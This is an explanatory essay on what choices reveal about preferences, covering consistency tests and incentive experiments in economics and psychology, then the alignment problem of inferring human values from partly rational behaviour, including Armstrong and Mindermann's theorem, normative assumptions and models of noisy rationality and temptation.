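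According to the modern statement of Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, a finite set of choices from budgets like these satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra food adds less utility the more she already has.) If utility didn't have to increase with the amount of food, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit all possible choices, because someone who didn't care what she ate might buy any basket.

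Afriat also proposed a consistency index, which measures how serious the conflicts are. It is the largest fraction *e*, between 0 and 1, such that no conflict remains if the observer treats each budget as only *e* times its actual size. The woman spent 10 each week, and the basket she rejected cost 8. If the observer counts only 8 of her 10, the rejected basket costs exactly that amount, not less, so she might like both baskets equally. Her index is 8/10, or 0.8.

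This kind of inconsistency can cost a person money, through what economists call a money pump. A trader who knew how she would choose could buy the salad basket for 8 at week 1's prices and the soup basket for 8 at week 2's prices. He could then swap each for the basket she had paid 10 for that week, gaining 2 each time.

Two choices make a weak test, though. At these prices, the woman's choices conflict only if she buys more than 3⅓ soups in week 1, when she could afford up to 5, and more than 3⅓ salads in week 2. One of Becker's random shoppers would do each a third of the time, so she would contradict herself only one time in nine.

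### Twenty-five choices in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues used a much tougher version of the test in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They asked 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands to make 25 choices each. In each round, a person divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing from the divisions shown on a line on the screen. One line might allow 50 blue points, 100 red points or a mixture, so that getting each blue point meant giving up two red ones. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it paid each person for one randomly chosen round, at 25 cents a point.

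The average consistency index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random on each line, as Becker's shoppers do, and these averaged 0.659. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. Every simulated person contradicted herself at least once, but 22.8% of the real people never did.

The index depends heavily on a person's worst conflict, so one careless click can lower it a lot. By another measure, about 22 of a typical person's 25 choices were consistent with one another. This is good evidence that most people's choices in this task were somewhat consistent, and that few were perfectly so.

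Households also had 15–19% more wealth when the person who managed their money scored one standard deviation higher on consistency in the experiment. Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education and occupations, and the link hardly changed when they also accounted for earlier income and attitudes to risk. They think the consistency score reflects a general ability to make decisions. That is plausible, since the wealth came from years of decisions outside the experiment, but an unmeasured difference between the households could still explain the link.

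### Consistent but mistaken

A person can score a perfect 1 while needlessly giving up money. If someone puts all her points in the blue account in every round, her choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. But on the line that allows 50 blue points or 100 red ones, she gives up a 50% chance of 100 points for a 50% chance of 50. Only 29 people almost always chose the same end of the line, but many made smaller mistakes of the same kind.

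Choi and colleagues detected these mistakes by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the colours swapped. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so a sensible person should treat a line and its mirror image alike. Anyone who put more points in the more expensive account than the cheaper one would contradict the mirror image of her choice. Adding the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

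People can also be consistent because they find a problem hard. Someone who doesn't want to compare the accounts may always split her points equally between them. Her choices will look like those of a person who hates risk so much that she wants the same payment whichever account the computer picks. Choi and colleagues point out that the preferences inferred from such a rule may not be her true ones.

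Consistency doesn't show that someone's aims are good either, since the smoker who walks a mile for cigarettes could be perfectly consistent.

### Do higher stakes remove mistakes?

If people make mistakes only because little is at stake, larger rewards should eliminate those mistakes. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people could earn by doing well. They included studies they already knew of, so the sample wasn't random. The most common result was that pay made no difference to average performance.

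Pay helped most when a task needed effort more than skill. In one study, people tried to remember 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a firm. Those on a flat fee recalled an average of 9.8, while those paid for each correct answer recalled 12.0. But when people only had to recognise the controls on a longer list, the incentive raised the average only from 15.8 to 16.3. In another study, people predicted which students had won honours and could use a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid people generally used it and got 66% right. People who earned ten cents a prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63% right.

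Camerer and Hogarth also concluded that no replicated study had eliminated violations of rationality purely by raising the reward. More recent evidence is similarly mixed. According to *VoxEU's How financial incentives affect performance*, typical estimates of the correlation between incentives and performance range from 0 to 0.2, though some are negative.

Most earlier experiments on mistakes in reasoning offered fairly small sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested very large ones on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students could win 130 shillings for a correct answer and others 13,000, which was more than the median student's monthly income. In one problem, students had to give the probability that a 40-year-old woman who had tested positive at a breast cancer screening had the disease. The students were told that 1% of women her age who attend screening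 have it, and that the test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't.

Among 1,000 such women, about 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or 7.8%, have cancer. People usually give a much higher figure because they pay too little attention to how rare the disease is. This mistake is called base-rate neglect. Some students made it less often when the problem used numbers of women instead of percentages.

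The students also had to test a rule by choosing which two of four cards to turn over. In an abstract version, the rule was that every card with an even number on one side was green on the other. In a familiar version, it was that everybody drinking alcohol in a bar was at least 18. Other questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The table gives approximate shares of correct answers.

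| Task | Bonus of 130 shillings | Bonus of 13,000 shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, drinking age | 59% | 62% |

The improvement was statistically significant only on the questions with a tempting answer. In another task, the students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. Each increase of 10 in that number raised their estimates by about 5, whichever bonus they could win.

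The students responded to the larger bonus by spending 39% longer on each question. But across the tasks, students who spent another minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Enke and colleagues suggest that many of the students lacked a good way of looking at the problem and rarely found one by trying harder.

Even so, the students did better than chance. There are 16 ways to turn over some, all or none of four cards, so somebody choosing at random would be right about 6% of the time. With the larger bonus, students were right 14% of the time on the abstract rule and 62% on the drinking rule, although the two problems have the same logic. They were partly rational on both problems, but how rational they looked depended greatly on the wording.

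The experiment used brief, unfamiliar problems and gave participants no chance to practise. Camerer and Hogarth point out that, over several years, high stakes might give people a reason to learn the skills they lack. A doctor who interprets screening results every week has more opportunity to learn about base rates than a student who sees one question.

### Random and systematic errors

Camerer and Hogarth found that higher pay often makes people's answers less scattered without changing the average. This would make sense if effort reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose four people answer the screening question with 2%, 5%, 10% and 14%. Their errors almost cancel out, because the average of 7.75% is close to the correct answer. Four others share a mistaken idea and answer 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, which average 80%. If a large bonus makes these four calculate more carefully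 from the same idea, they may all answer 80%, which leaves their average error unchanged.

Choi and colleagues also simulated people who make only random errors. These people choose an option *x* with probability proportional to *e*^(*γU*(*x*)), where *U*(*x*) is its utility and *γ* measures how sensitive they are to differences in utility. When *γ* is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they choose the best option more reliably. Alignment researchers call this assumption noisy rationality.

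Noisy rationality predicts that errors will become rare as the stakes rise. Suppose someone chooses between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time for a small bonus, so the odds of a right answer are 1.5 to 1. If a bonus 100 times as large is worth only ten times as much to her, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and she should be right 98% of the time. The students in Nairobi improved far less than this. On questions with a tempting wrong answer, about half of all responses were that answer, which purely random errors would not explain either.

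The consistency index can miss systematic errors. Someone who wrongly believed the blue account was twice as likely to pay as the red one could still make perfectly consistent choices. She would then seem to have a preference she doesn't have, like the commuter who was wrong about the main road.

### Explaining a choice by adding a goal

An observer can also make the opposite error and treat a sensible choice as a mistake. The woman who bought more soup when it was expensive may have done so because that week was freezing and the next was warm. If so, she had good reasons for both choices, and only an observer who ignored the weather would think they conflicted. Choi and colleagues allow for this possibility. A hidden circumstance can make a person's choices appear to conflict only if it changes between them.

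This raises the objection that an observer who tries hard enough can rationalise any behaviour. If cold weather doesn't explain why the woman bought soup, perhaps she was expecting a guest or felt sorry for the seller. Explanations that add a new circumstance for every choice always fit but predict nothing, as do goals made up afterwards, so calling her rational on these terms is empty.

The weather explanation is better than this because it could turn out to be false. It applies the same rule every week, and the observer can check which weeks were cold with a thermometer, without looking at what she bought. It also predicts that she will choose salad in the next warm week, even if salad is expensive. If she buys soup instead, the observer should drop the explanation or count the purchase as an error, rather than add a sudden craving to account for it.

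Becker's random shoppers help to check how much an explanation rules out. If a theory with several hidden circumstances fits most random choosers as well as it fits real people, its fit to real people is weak evidence for it. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* reviews six experiments that used random choosers as the alternative to rational choice. It also argues that saying people merely behave as if they were rational is a weak defence of the theory, and that this defence has had a bad influence on the design of such experiments.

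Resource-rational explanations, which assume that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, can be tested in the same way. If a student ignores base rates only to save effort on a question that hardly matters, she should do better when a month's income depends on the answer. Enke and colleagues note that a 2018 model of this kind by Falk Lieder and colleagues predicts that larger rewards will weaken the influence of irrelevant numbers, but the larger bonus did not weaken it. This counts against that model, though not against every resource-rational explanation, because some people may not have known a better method to put the effort into.

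Tests like these can rule out some explanations, but they don't always distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference. The people who put everything in the blue account may have misunderstood the game, or they may have liked blue enough to give up money for it. Choi and colleagues treat such choices as errors because a preference for fewer points at the same odds is hard to justify. Nearly everyone would agree, but that judgement depends on a view about what people sensibly want, because the choices fit a love of blue perfectly.

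## Why does behaviour alone not settle what a person values?

Nobody can tell from a person's choices alone whether she misunderstood the game with the two accounts or simply loved blue. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the same doubt applies to everything people do. Even an observer who knew what someone would do in every situation could not work out from that alone what the person wants.

### One policy, many explanations

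The observer knows the policy *π* and wants to find the reward function *R*, but she doesn't know the planner *p*, which turns *R* into *π* (*p*(*R*) = *π*). This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to work out one of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. A man with such a planner might cycle to work whether he loves cycling, hates it, or cares only about something unrelated. So his behaviour doesn't limit what his reward function could be, and it barely limits what his planner could be.

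Three explanations of this kind are especially easy to construct. Suppose a worker stays late in weeks when her firm offers a bonus and goes home on time otherwise. The table shows three pairs of planner and reward function that fit her behaviour perfectly.

| In symbols | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | Ignores rewards and always produces her actual behaviour | 0 for everything |
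| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. On the first line she wants nothing, on the second she never makes a mistake, and on the third she always does the worst possible thing.

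### Wanting the bonus or dreading it

A more sensible explanation is that the worker values the bonus at 10 and a free evening at 4, and picks whichever she values more. In a bonus week she stays late. In other weeks staying late brings her nothing, so she goes home.

Now suppose that she dislikes both, valuing the bonus at −10 and the free evening at −4, and that her planner always picks the option she likes least. She stays late in a bonus week because −10 is worse than −4, and goes home in other weeks because −4 is worse than the 0 she gets from staying late without a bonus. If the firm cuts the bonus so that its value shrinks to 3 if she likes it, or −3 if she dislikes it, she stops staying late in either case.

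Any explanation that combines a planner *p* with a reward function *R* can be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −*p* as the one that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The pairs (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) therefore predict the same response to every bonus, fine and award. Safelite's installers fitted more glass under the piece rate, but their output would have been the same if they had hated money and planned against their own preferences. The consistency index can't distinguish the two explanations either, because choices that maximise a utility function also minimise its negative.

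This is a problem for the claim that people are partly rational. The worker who wants the bonus and the one who dreads it behave identically, but the first pursues her goals better than chance and the second does much worse than chance. Experimenters can score people's performance only by assuming they know what those people want. Enke and colleagues, for example, assumed that students in Nairobi wanted to win 13,000 shillings, which is a very safe assumption but not one that the students' answers could have established.

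The same behaviour can fit different theories of what a person values. A reader of Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day. An AI might conclude that he would rather not, but can't wake up without it. It might also notice that he would want more heroin if he tried it, and conclude that he wants heroin now and avoids it by mistake. Most people would find the first theory much more reasonable, but his behaviour doesn't favour it, since both theories can fit everything he does.

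In the post, Armstrong compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, because any result that refuted one would refute the other. This hardly matters, since an engineer would get the same answers from either. The two explanations of the worker also give the same predictions, but a machine acting on one would help her earn bonuses, while a machine acting on the other would protect her from them.

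### How bad could a wrong guess be?

In this field, regret means the value lost by not acting in the best possible way. If *V*\*(*R*) is the most that a reward function *R* allows, and *V*(*π*, *R*) is what a policy *π* achieves, then Reg(*π*, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*π*, *R*). Here the policy belongs to the machine that is trying to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy *π* when the true reward function could be anything:

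max over *R* of Reg(*π*, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over *π*′ and *R* of Reg(*π*′, *R*)

So whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose it must choose once between helping the worker earn her bonus and preventing her from earning it, and each action is worth between −1 and 1 to her. At worst, it takes an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1, which is a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, it gets 0 on average in that case, which is a regret of 1. No other strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

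The bound doesn't show how likely the worst case is. It also isn't new, as a referee pointed out in the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper. The referee thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest dealing with uncertainty about rewards by choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the reward functions that fit the evidence. This is sensible if those functions broadly agree. But when every reward function fits, the machine in the example can't do better than toss its coin.

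Assuming a particular planner helps much more. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains what remains uncertain if the observer assumes noisy rationality and knows how actions lead from one state to the next. Two reward functions then produce the same policy only if they differ by an amount of the form

Φ(*s*) − *β*E[Φ(*s*′)]

where Φ gives each state *s* any number, E[Φ(*s*′)] is the average of that number over the states that might come next, and *β* is the discount on rewards that arrive one step later. It is as if a café took a deposit from everyone who came in and returned it with interest when they left. Nobody would have a reason to visit more or less often, so an observer couldn't tell from people's visits whether the café charged a deposit.

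An observer who assumes noisy rationality can therefore rule out the possibility that the worker dreads bonuses. She can sometimes reduce the remaining uncertainty by watching people in situations where the same actions have different consequences. But if she doesn't know the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies however many situations she watches. The students in Nairobi made errors that noisy rationality doesn't predict, so assuming it can lead her to infer the wrong values.

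### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Physicists reject the angels because relativity explains the same facts without them. An observer might hope to reject the degenerate pairs too, for the sake of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A million nines are simple because a short program can print them, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits.

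Their argument starts from the fact that a program can generate the worker's behaviour from any planner and reward function that fit it, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy, because a program that already contains it needs only a short addition, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". They must therefore be among the simplest explanations. The reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*) is about as simple as (*p*, *R*), because it adds only two minus signs.

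These results hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable programming language, in which the additions are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Someone could invent a language that writes the correct explanation as a single 0 and makes all the others extremely long, but this wouldn't help the observer much, because she would have to know the correct explanation first.

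Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones, but their results don't prove this and their reasons are informal. A full account of a person would have to say how strong each of her biases is. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and people sometimes change their own after hearing an argument. In an earlier draft, Armstrong and Mindermann derived the claim from an assumption that a person's biases are complicated to describe even for someone who knows her whole policy. A NIPS referee called this a strong assumption that the draft didn't justify, but found their later explanation convincing.

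The conjecture is still open to doubt, because a person's behaviour is complicated too. Perhaps people do have wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, and the shortest program for their behaviour includes both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the correct explanation, because they would have to contain it. The same worry arises in physics, where someone could claim that there are no laws and that the starting conditions list every event. Few physicists would conclude from this that simplicity is a useless guide.

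This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't deal with the reversed pair. A strict preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its length, so one three digits longer is one eighth as likely. A difference of three digits could be enough to choose between the worker who wants the bonus and the one who dreads it. But picking the smallest number from a list takes no more code than picking the largest, so the shorter program could easily be the wrong one.

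Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. An observer looking for the simplest reward function should conclude that the worker values nothing, and one looking for the simplest planner should choose the greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that counting a program's running time doesn't help. Rohin Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's first version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models would fail too.

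### Fruit, Doritos and heroin

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on perverse planners. He considers a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. When the vents are open, it seems natural to say that the thermostat wants the house to be warm. If somebody blocks the upstairs vents, it does nothing about them and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. An observer could cover both cases by saying that it wants to send a signal whenever one voltage is lower than another, but the word "wants" would then add nothing to a description of its wiring.

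Steiner thinks that different descriptions of what a person wants work in different environments, and he uses himself as an example. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would behave as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, he eats those instead, so it is more accurate to say he wants things that taste good. If somebody pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave as if he wanted more heroin, and predicting this would require some knowledge of anatomy and chemistry. Steiner accepts that people want things in the everyday sense, but he denies that any one of these descriptions gives his true values.

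If he is right, an observer who knew how to correct for all of Steiner's mistakes would still have to decide how to describe what Steiner wants. Eating Doritos is a mistake if he wants to be well nourished, but not if he wants tasty food. A machine that learned his values would stock his kitchen differently depending on which description it used.

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, replied that nobody could in practice predict complicated human behaviour without attributing wants to people. Someone who modelled people as elaborate thermostats would not predict that one of them would write an essay comparing people to thermostats. She also pointed out that anyone who assumes that Garry Kasparov wants to win at chess and is good at it can predict that he will beat a random opponent. Without that assumption, they would have to predict his moves, which would require playing as well as he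 does.

Steiner answered that a model might divide the role of "wants" among several psychological parts that sometimes conflict, none of which alone represents what the person wants. Taylor doubted that such a model could predict people cleverer than whoever built it. But she accepted that an AI might not need to attribute wants, even though people do.

Taylor's argument gives a good reason to describe people as having goals, but it doesn't show which goals they have. The prediction about Kasparov works equally well if he wants to win, wants to be famous or needs the prize money. It would even work if he wanted to lose but consistently chose moves that worked against that goal. A description of what someone wants can therefore be necessary for predicting their behaviour but too imprecise to specify what a machine should do.

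### How people read each other

People seem to distinguish values from mistakes in other people's behaviour every day, although the theorem implies that this is impossible. *Dangerous Ground* (2022) gives the example of a parent chasing a child who is running along a cliff. Both are in the same dangerous place, but anyone watching will probably think that the child doesn't know about the danger, and that the parent knows and accepts it because the child matters so much.

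This ability begins early. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward in which six- and nine-month-old infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the objects. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the new object than when it reached to a new place for the old object. They had apparently understood the reach as aimed at the object rather than the place.

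Infants seem to treat a reach for an object as evidence of a preference only when another object was available. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that infants who have seen a hand grasp an object that was there alone typically aren't surprised when the hand later reaches for something else. Economists similarly treat a choice as revealing a preference only if other options were available.

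But infants can infer a goal without seeing the agent choose between objects, if its action looks efficient. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, infants watched an agent go around an obstacle to reach a single object. They expected it to keep approaching that object even after a second one appeared. A comparison group saw the agent take the same path with no obstacle there, and the researchers predicted that these infants would not form this expectation. Infants seem to look for a reason for the detour, as James did in his example of Romeo and the wall.

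Infants also use effort to judge how much someone wants something. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) describes a 2017 finding by Liu and colleagues. When an agent would climb a steep hill to reach one goal but not another, ten-month-olds expected it to prefer the goal it had climbed for. Older infants also expect people to save effort. In *Better Together* (2024), 14-month-olds looked at an agent for an average of 10.3 seconds when it reached its goal the hard way and 8.1 seconds when it took an easier way.

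Looking times show only that infants tell two events apart and find one less expected, as *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains. They don't show what infants think a goal is. Still, the results fit together well if infants assume that others act efficiently. Without that assumption, an agent that climbed a hill for one goal but not for another could equally have preferred the second goal.

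In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum asked adults to watch animated figures move through simple mazes and judge which goal each figure was heading for. They also built a mathematical model based on noisy rationality, the assumption that agents usually but not always act efficiently to reach their goals. The model used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, and its results closely matched the adults' judgements.

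For example, suppose a figure is equally likely to want A or B, and each step it takes is towards its goal 80% of the time and otherwise towards the other. After one step towards A, the probability that it wants A is 0.8. After two, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the observer assumed instead that the figure steps away from its goal 80% of the time, the same two steps would make her about 94% sure that it wanted B.

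The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people's ability to read each other's goals doesn't refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Shared assumptions would also explain why observers often agree. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since observers with the same mistaken assumption would agree too.

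The assumptions people use to explain behaviour vary between cultures. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller found that Americans more often explained behaviour by a person's character, while Indians more often explained the same behaviour by the person's circumstances. If someone fails to repay a loan, one observer might conclude that he doesn't care about his debts, and another that he couldn't afford to pay.

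### Taking people at their word

An obvious normative assumption is that people mean what they say. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. An observer who assumes nothing hears only sounds, and the person may simply like making one sound after receiving a sword and another after receiving a phone.

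If the observer assumes that expressions of regret are truthful, she can conclude that he prefers the sword. But he may still plan perversely, because he may have wanted to lie about his preference and failed. She can learn more by letting him influence which gift he receives. If he tries to get the sword and then says he is glad to have it, she can suppose that he plans well in both cases, since it would be more complicated to explain why he is good at getting gifts but bad at lying. Simplicity helps her choose between these explanations once she has assumed that regret is truthful.

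The feelings people express aren't always a reliable guide to what they value. A man may thank his aunt warmly for a jumper and never wear it. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, but the observer must then assume that they answer truthfully. He argues that observation can't show that a normative assumption is correct, so people have to judge whether it gives a good definition of what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann see their theorem as a case of David Hume's claim that facts can't establish what ought to be without some further assumption.

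### Could brains or evolution supply the assumptions?

Two people can behave identically while different things happen in their heads, so evidence from inside the brain might separate explanations that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and neither explanation makes her irrational.

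If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see how she decides. One version of her would use the cards to calculate her probability of winning, and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate that probability from Bob's behaviour, and call if it was below a half. But reading the code helps only if the parts of the program do what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

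Knowing how something works doesn't always settle what it values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another until the outsider flips the switch back. An observer who had read the whole program could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, as forced brain surgery might override a person. She could also say that the machine wants to press the second button and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing.

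Armstrong is more hopeful about people. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he argues that researchers could identify people's internal judgements about which outcomes are better or worse, and that neuroscience can already help. This could in principle expose the worker who dreads bonuses, if her brain activity showed that she judged each one to be bad. But scientists would first have to know which brain activity means "bad". They would probably learn this by recording brain activity while people avoided something or complained about it, which assumes that people dislike what they avoid or complain about.

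Evolutionary fitness does not reliably distinguish damage to a person from a change in what he wants. One reader of Armstrong suggested that the machine with the switch is ambiguous only because it has no biology. If flipping a switch in a person made him less likely to survive and reproduce, that would suggest the switch had damaged him, not changed what he wanted. This test may work for a blow to the head, but contraception also reduces the number of children people have, and most people who use it are neither damaged nor mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about theories that treat human biases as good solutions to ancestral problems. Such theories might show which errors to expect, but they rest on the false assumption that people's goals are roughly what evolution selected for.

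Natural selection can't easily rule out perverse planners either, because it acts mostly on what animals do. An animal that wanted food but always avoided it would starve, but one that hated food and perversely ate it would survive as well as any other. Evolution may still explain why people share normative assumptions, since people who could predict their neighbours probably had an advantage. The assumptions would then be useful for prediction, but reversing both the planner and the values gives equally good predictions.

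A few obvious assumptions can rule out the strangest explanations. Another of Armstrong's readers said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. If the observer assumes that he did what he wanted, she can reject any explanation on which he would rather have stabbed himself or didn't care. Armstrong agreed that rejecting particular explanations is easy, but said that a vast number would remain, and that the observer might have to keep adding assumptions until she had practically specified the person's values herself.

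He doesn't think this is inevitable. In *“Normative assumptions” need not be complex*, he argues that a procedure for extracting people's values could be much simpler than the values themselves, partly because it only needs to work on humans. Nobody has yet written such a procedure for people in general, though researchers have made progress by modelling particular human errors.

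## How can values be inferred from people who are only partly rational?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that it would be hard to work out what a person wants even with unlimited computing power and a table listing what she would do after seeing anything she might ever see. A system could act as she does by copying the table, but people hope that AI systems will eventually do better than the best human experts, for example at designing a city or running a company. To do better than she does, a system must know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. Predicting her behaviour more accurately doesn't help with this, since a perfect prediction would include all her mistakes.

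Christiano calls inferring values from partly rational people with unlimited data and computing power the easy version of the problem, because real systems have limited amounts of both. He doubts that describing how people fall short of rationally pursuing fixed goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. But he accepts that a crude model of error can be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving across town, where people are roughly rational. Most research has begun with tasks like these. It always assumes something about how people choose, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that values can't be learned from behaviour alone.

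### Choosing the better option more often

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action *a* is proportional to *e*^(*γQ*(*a*)). As before, *γ* measures how sensitive the person is to differences in value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, count whatever an action leads to later as part of its value, *Q*(*a*). When there are only two options, A and B, the formula gives

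ln(P(A)/P(B)) = *γ*(*Q*(A) − *Q*(B))

Suppose a man eats at canteen A on 90% of days and at canteen B on the rest. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so *γ* times the difference in value is about 2.2. Canteen B then offers him a 5-dollar bonus for each visit, and he starts going to both equally often. The log-odds are now zero, so according to the model he values A at 5 dollars more than B, and *γ* is about 2.2/5, or 0.44 per dollar. If B offered 2 dollars instead, A would still be worth 3 dollars more to him, and the model predicts that he would choose A about 79% of the time.

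This calculation converts whatever drew him to A into dollars. If he went there out of habit, because it was close to his old office, the 5 dollars measures how much money it takes to overcome the habit. The prediction of 79% might still be correct, but a system that treated the 5 dollars as a measure of what he values could send him to A when he would have enjoyed B more.

Economists rely on this assumption too. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that their standard models of choices over time have the same structure as inverse reinforcement learning with noisy rationality. Developers of chat models usually make the same assumption when they train on pairwise ratings. Evaluators pick the better of two answers, and the developers fit a scoring model in which the log-odds of picking an answer depend on how far its score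 exceeds the other's. If evaluators tend to pick longer answers because these look more thorough, the scoring model will give longer answers higher scores, as if evaluators valued length itself.

Some errors in the model do no harm. If the observer thinks *γ* is twice its true value, she will infer differences in value that are all half their true size. She will still rank the options correctly and know how much of one thing the person would give up for another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this result for people whose choices are equally noisy throughout. It doesn't apply to someone who chooses meals carefully and insurance carelessly, who would seem to care less about insurance than they do.

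### Temptation and procrastination

Noise also can't account for someone who keeps making the same mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model of people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience.

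For example, suppose *k* is 1, and a woman values lunch at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. She starts eight minutes from the café and will pass a doughnut shop after five minutes. At the start, the lunch counts for 10/9, or 1.11, and the doughnut for 6/6, or 1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the lunch, still three minutes away, for only 10/4, or 2.5, so she goes in and has the doughnut. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues call people naive if they don't foresee their own temptation and sophisticated if they do.

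The researchers used Bayes' rule to work backwards from a person's route to her tastes, beliefs and impatience. In one test, a fictional person went to a doughnut shop on two walks and took a roundabout route to a vegetarian café on a third. A model that ignored temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the third walk as noise. The new model, which included temptation, gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because a detour around a doughnut shop makes sense for someone trying to resist it.

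Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, a nearly even split that only weakly supports the model. People agreed more clearly with the model in another experiment, where 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation for her route. But in both experiments the researchers could compare the model only with other people's opinions, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard.

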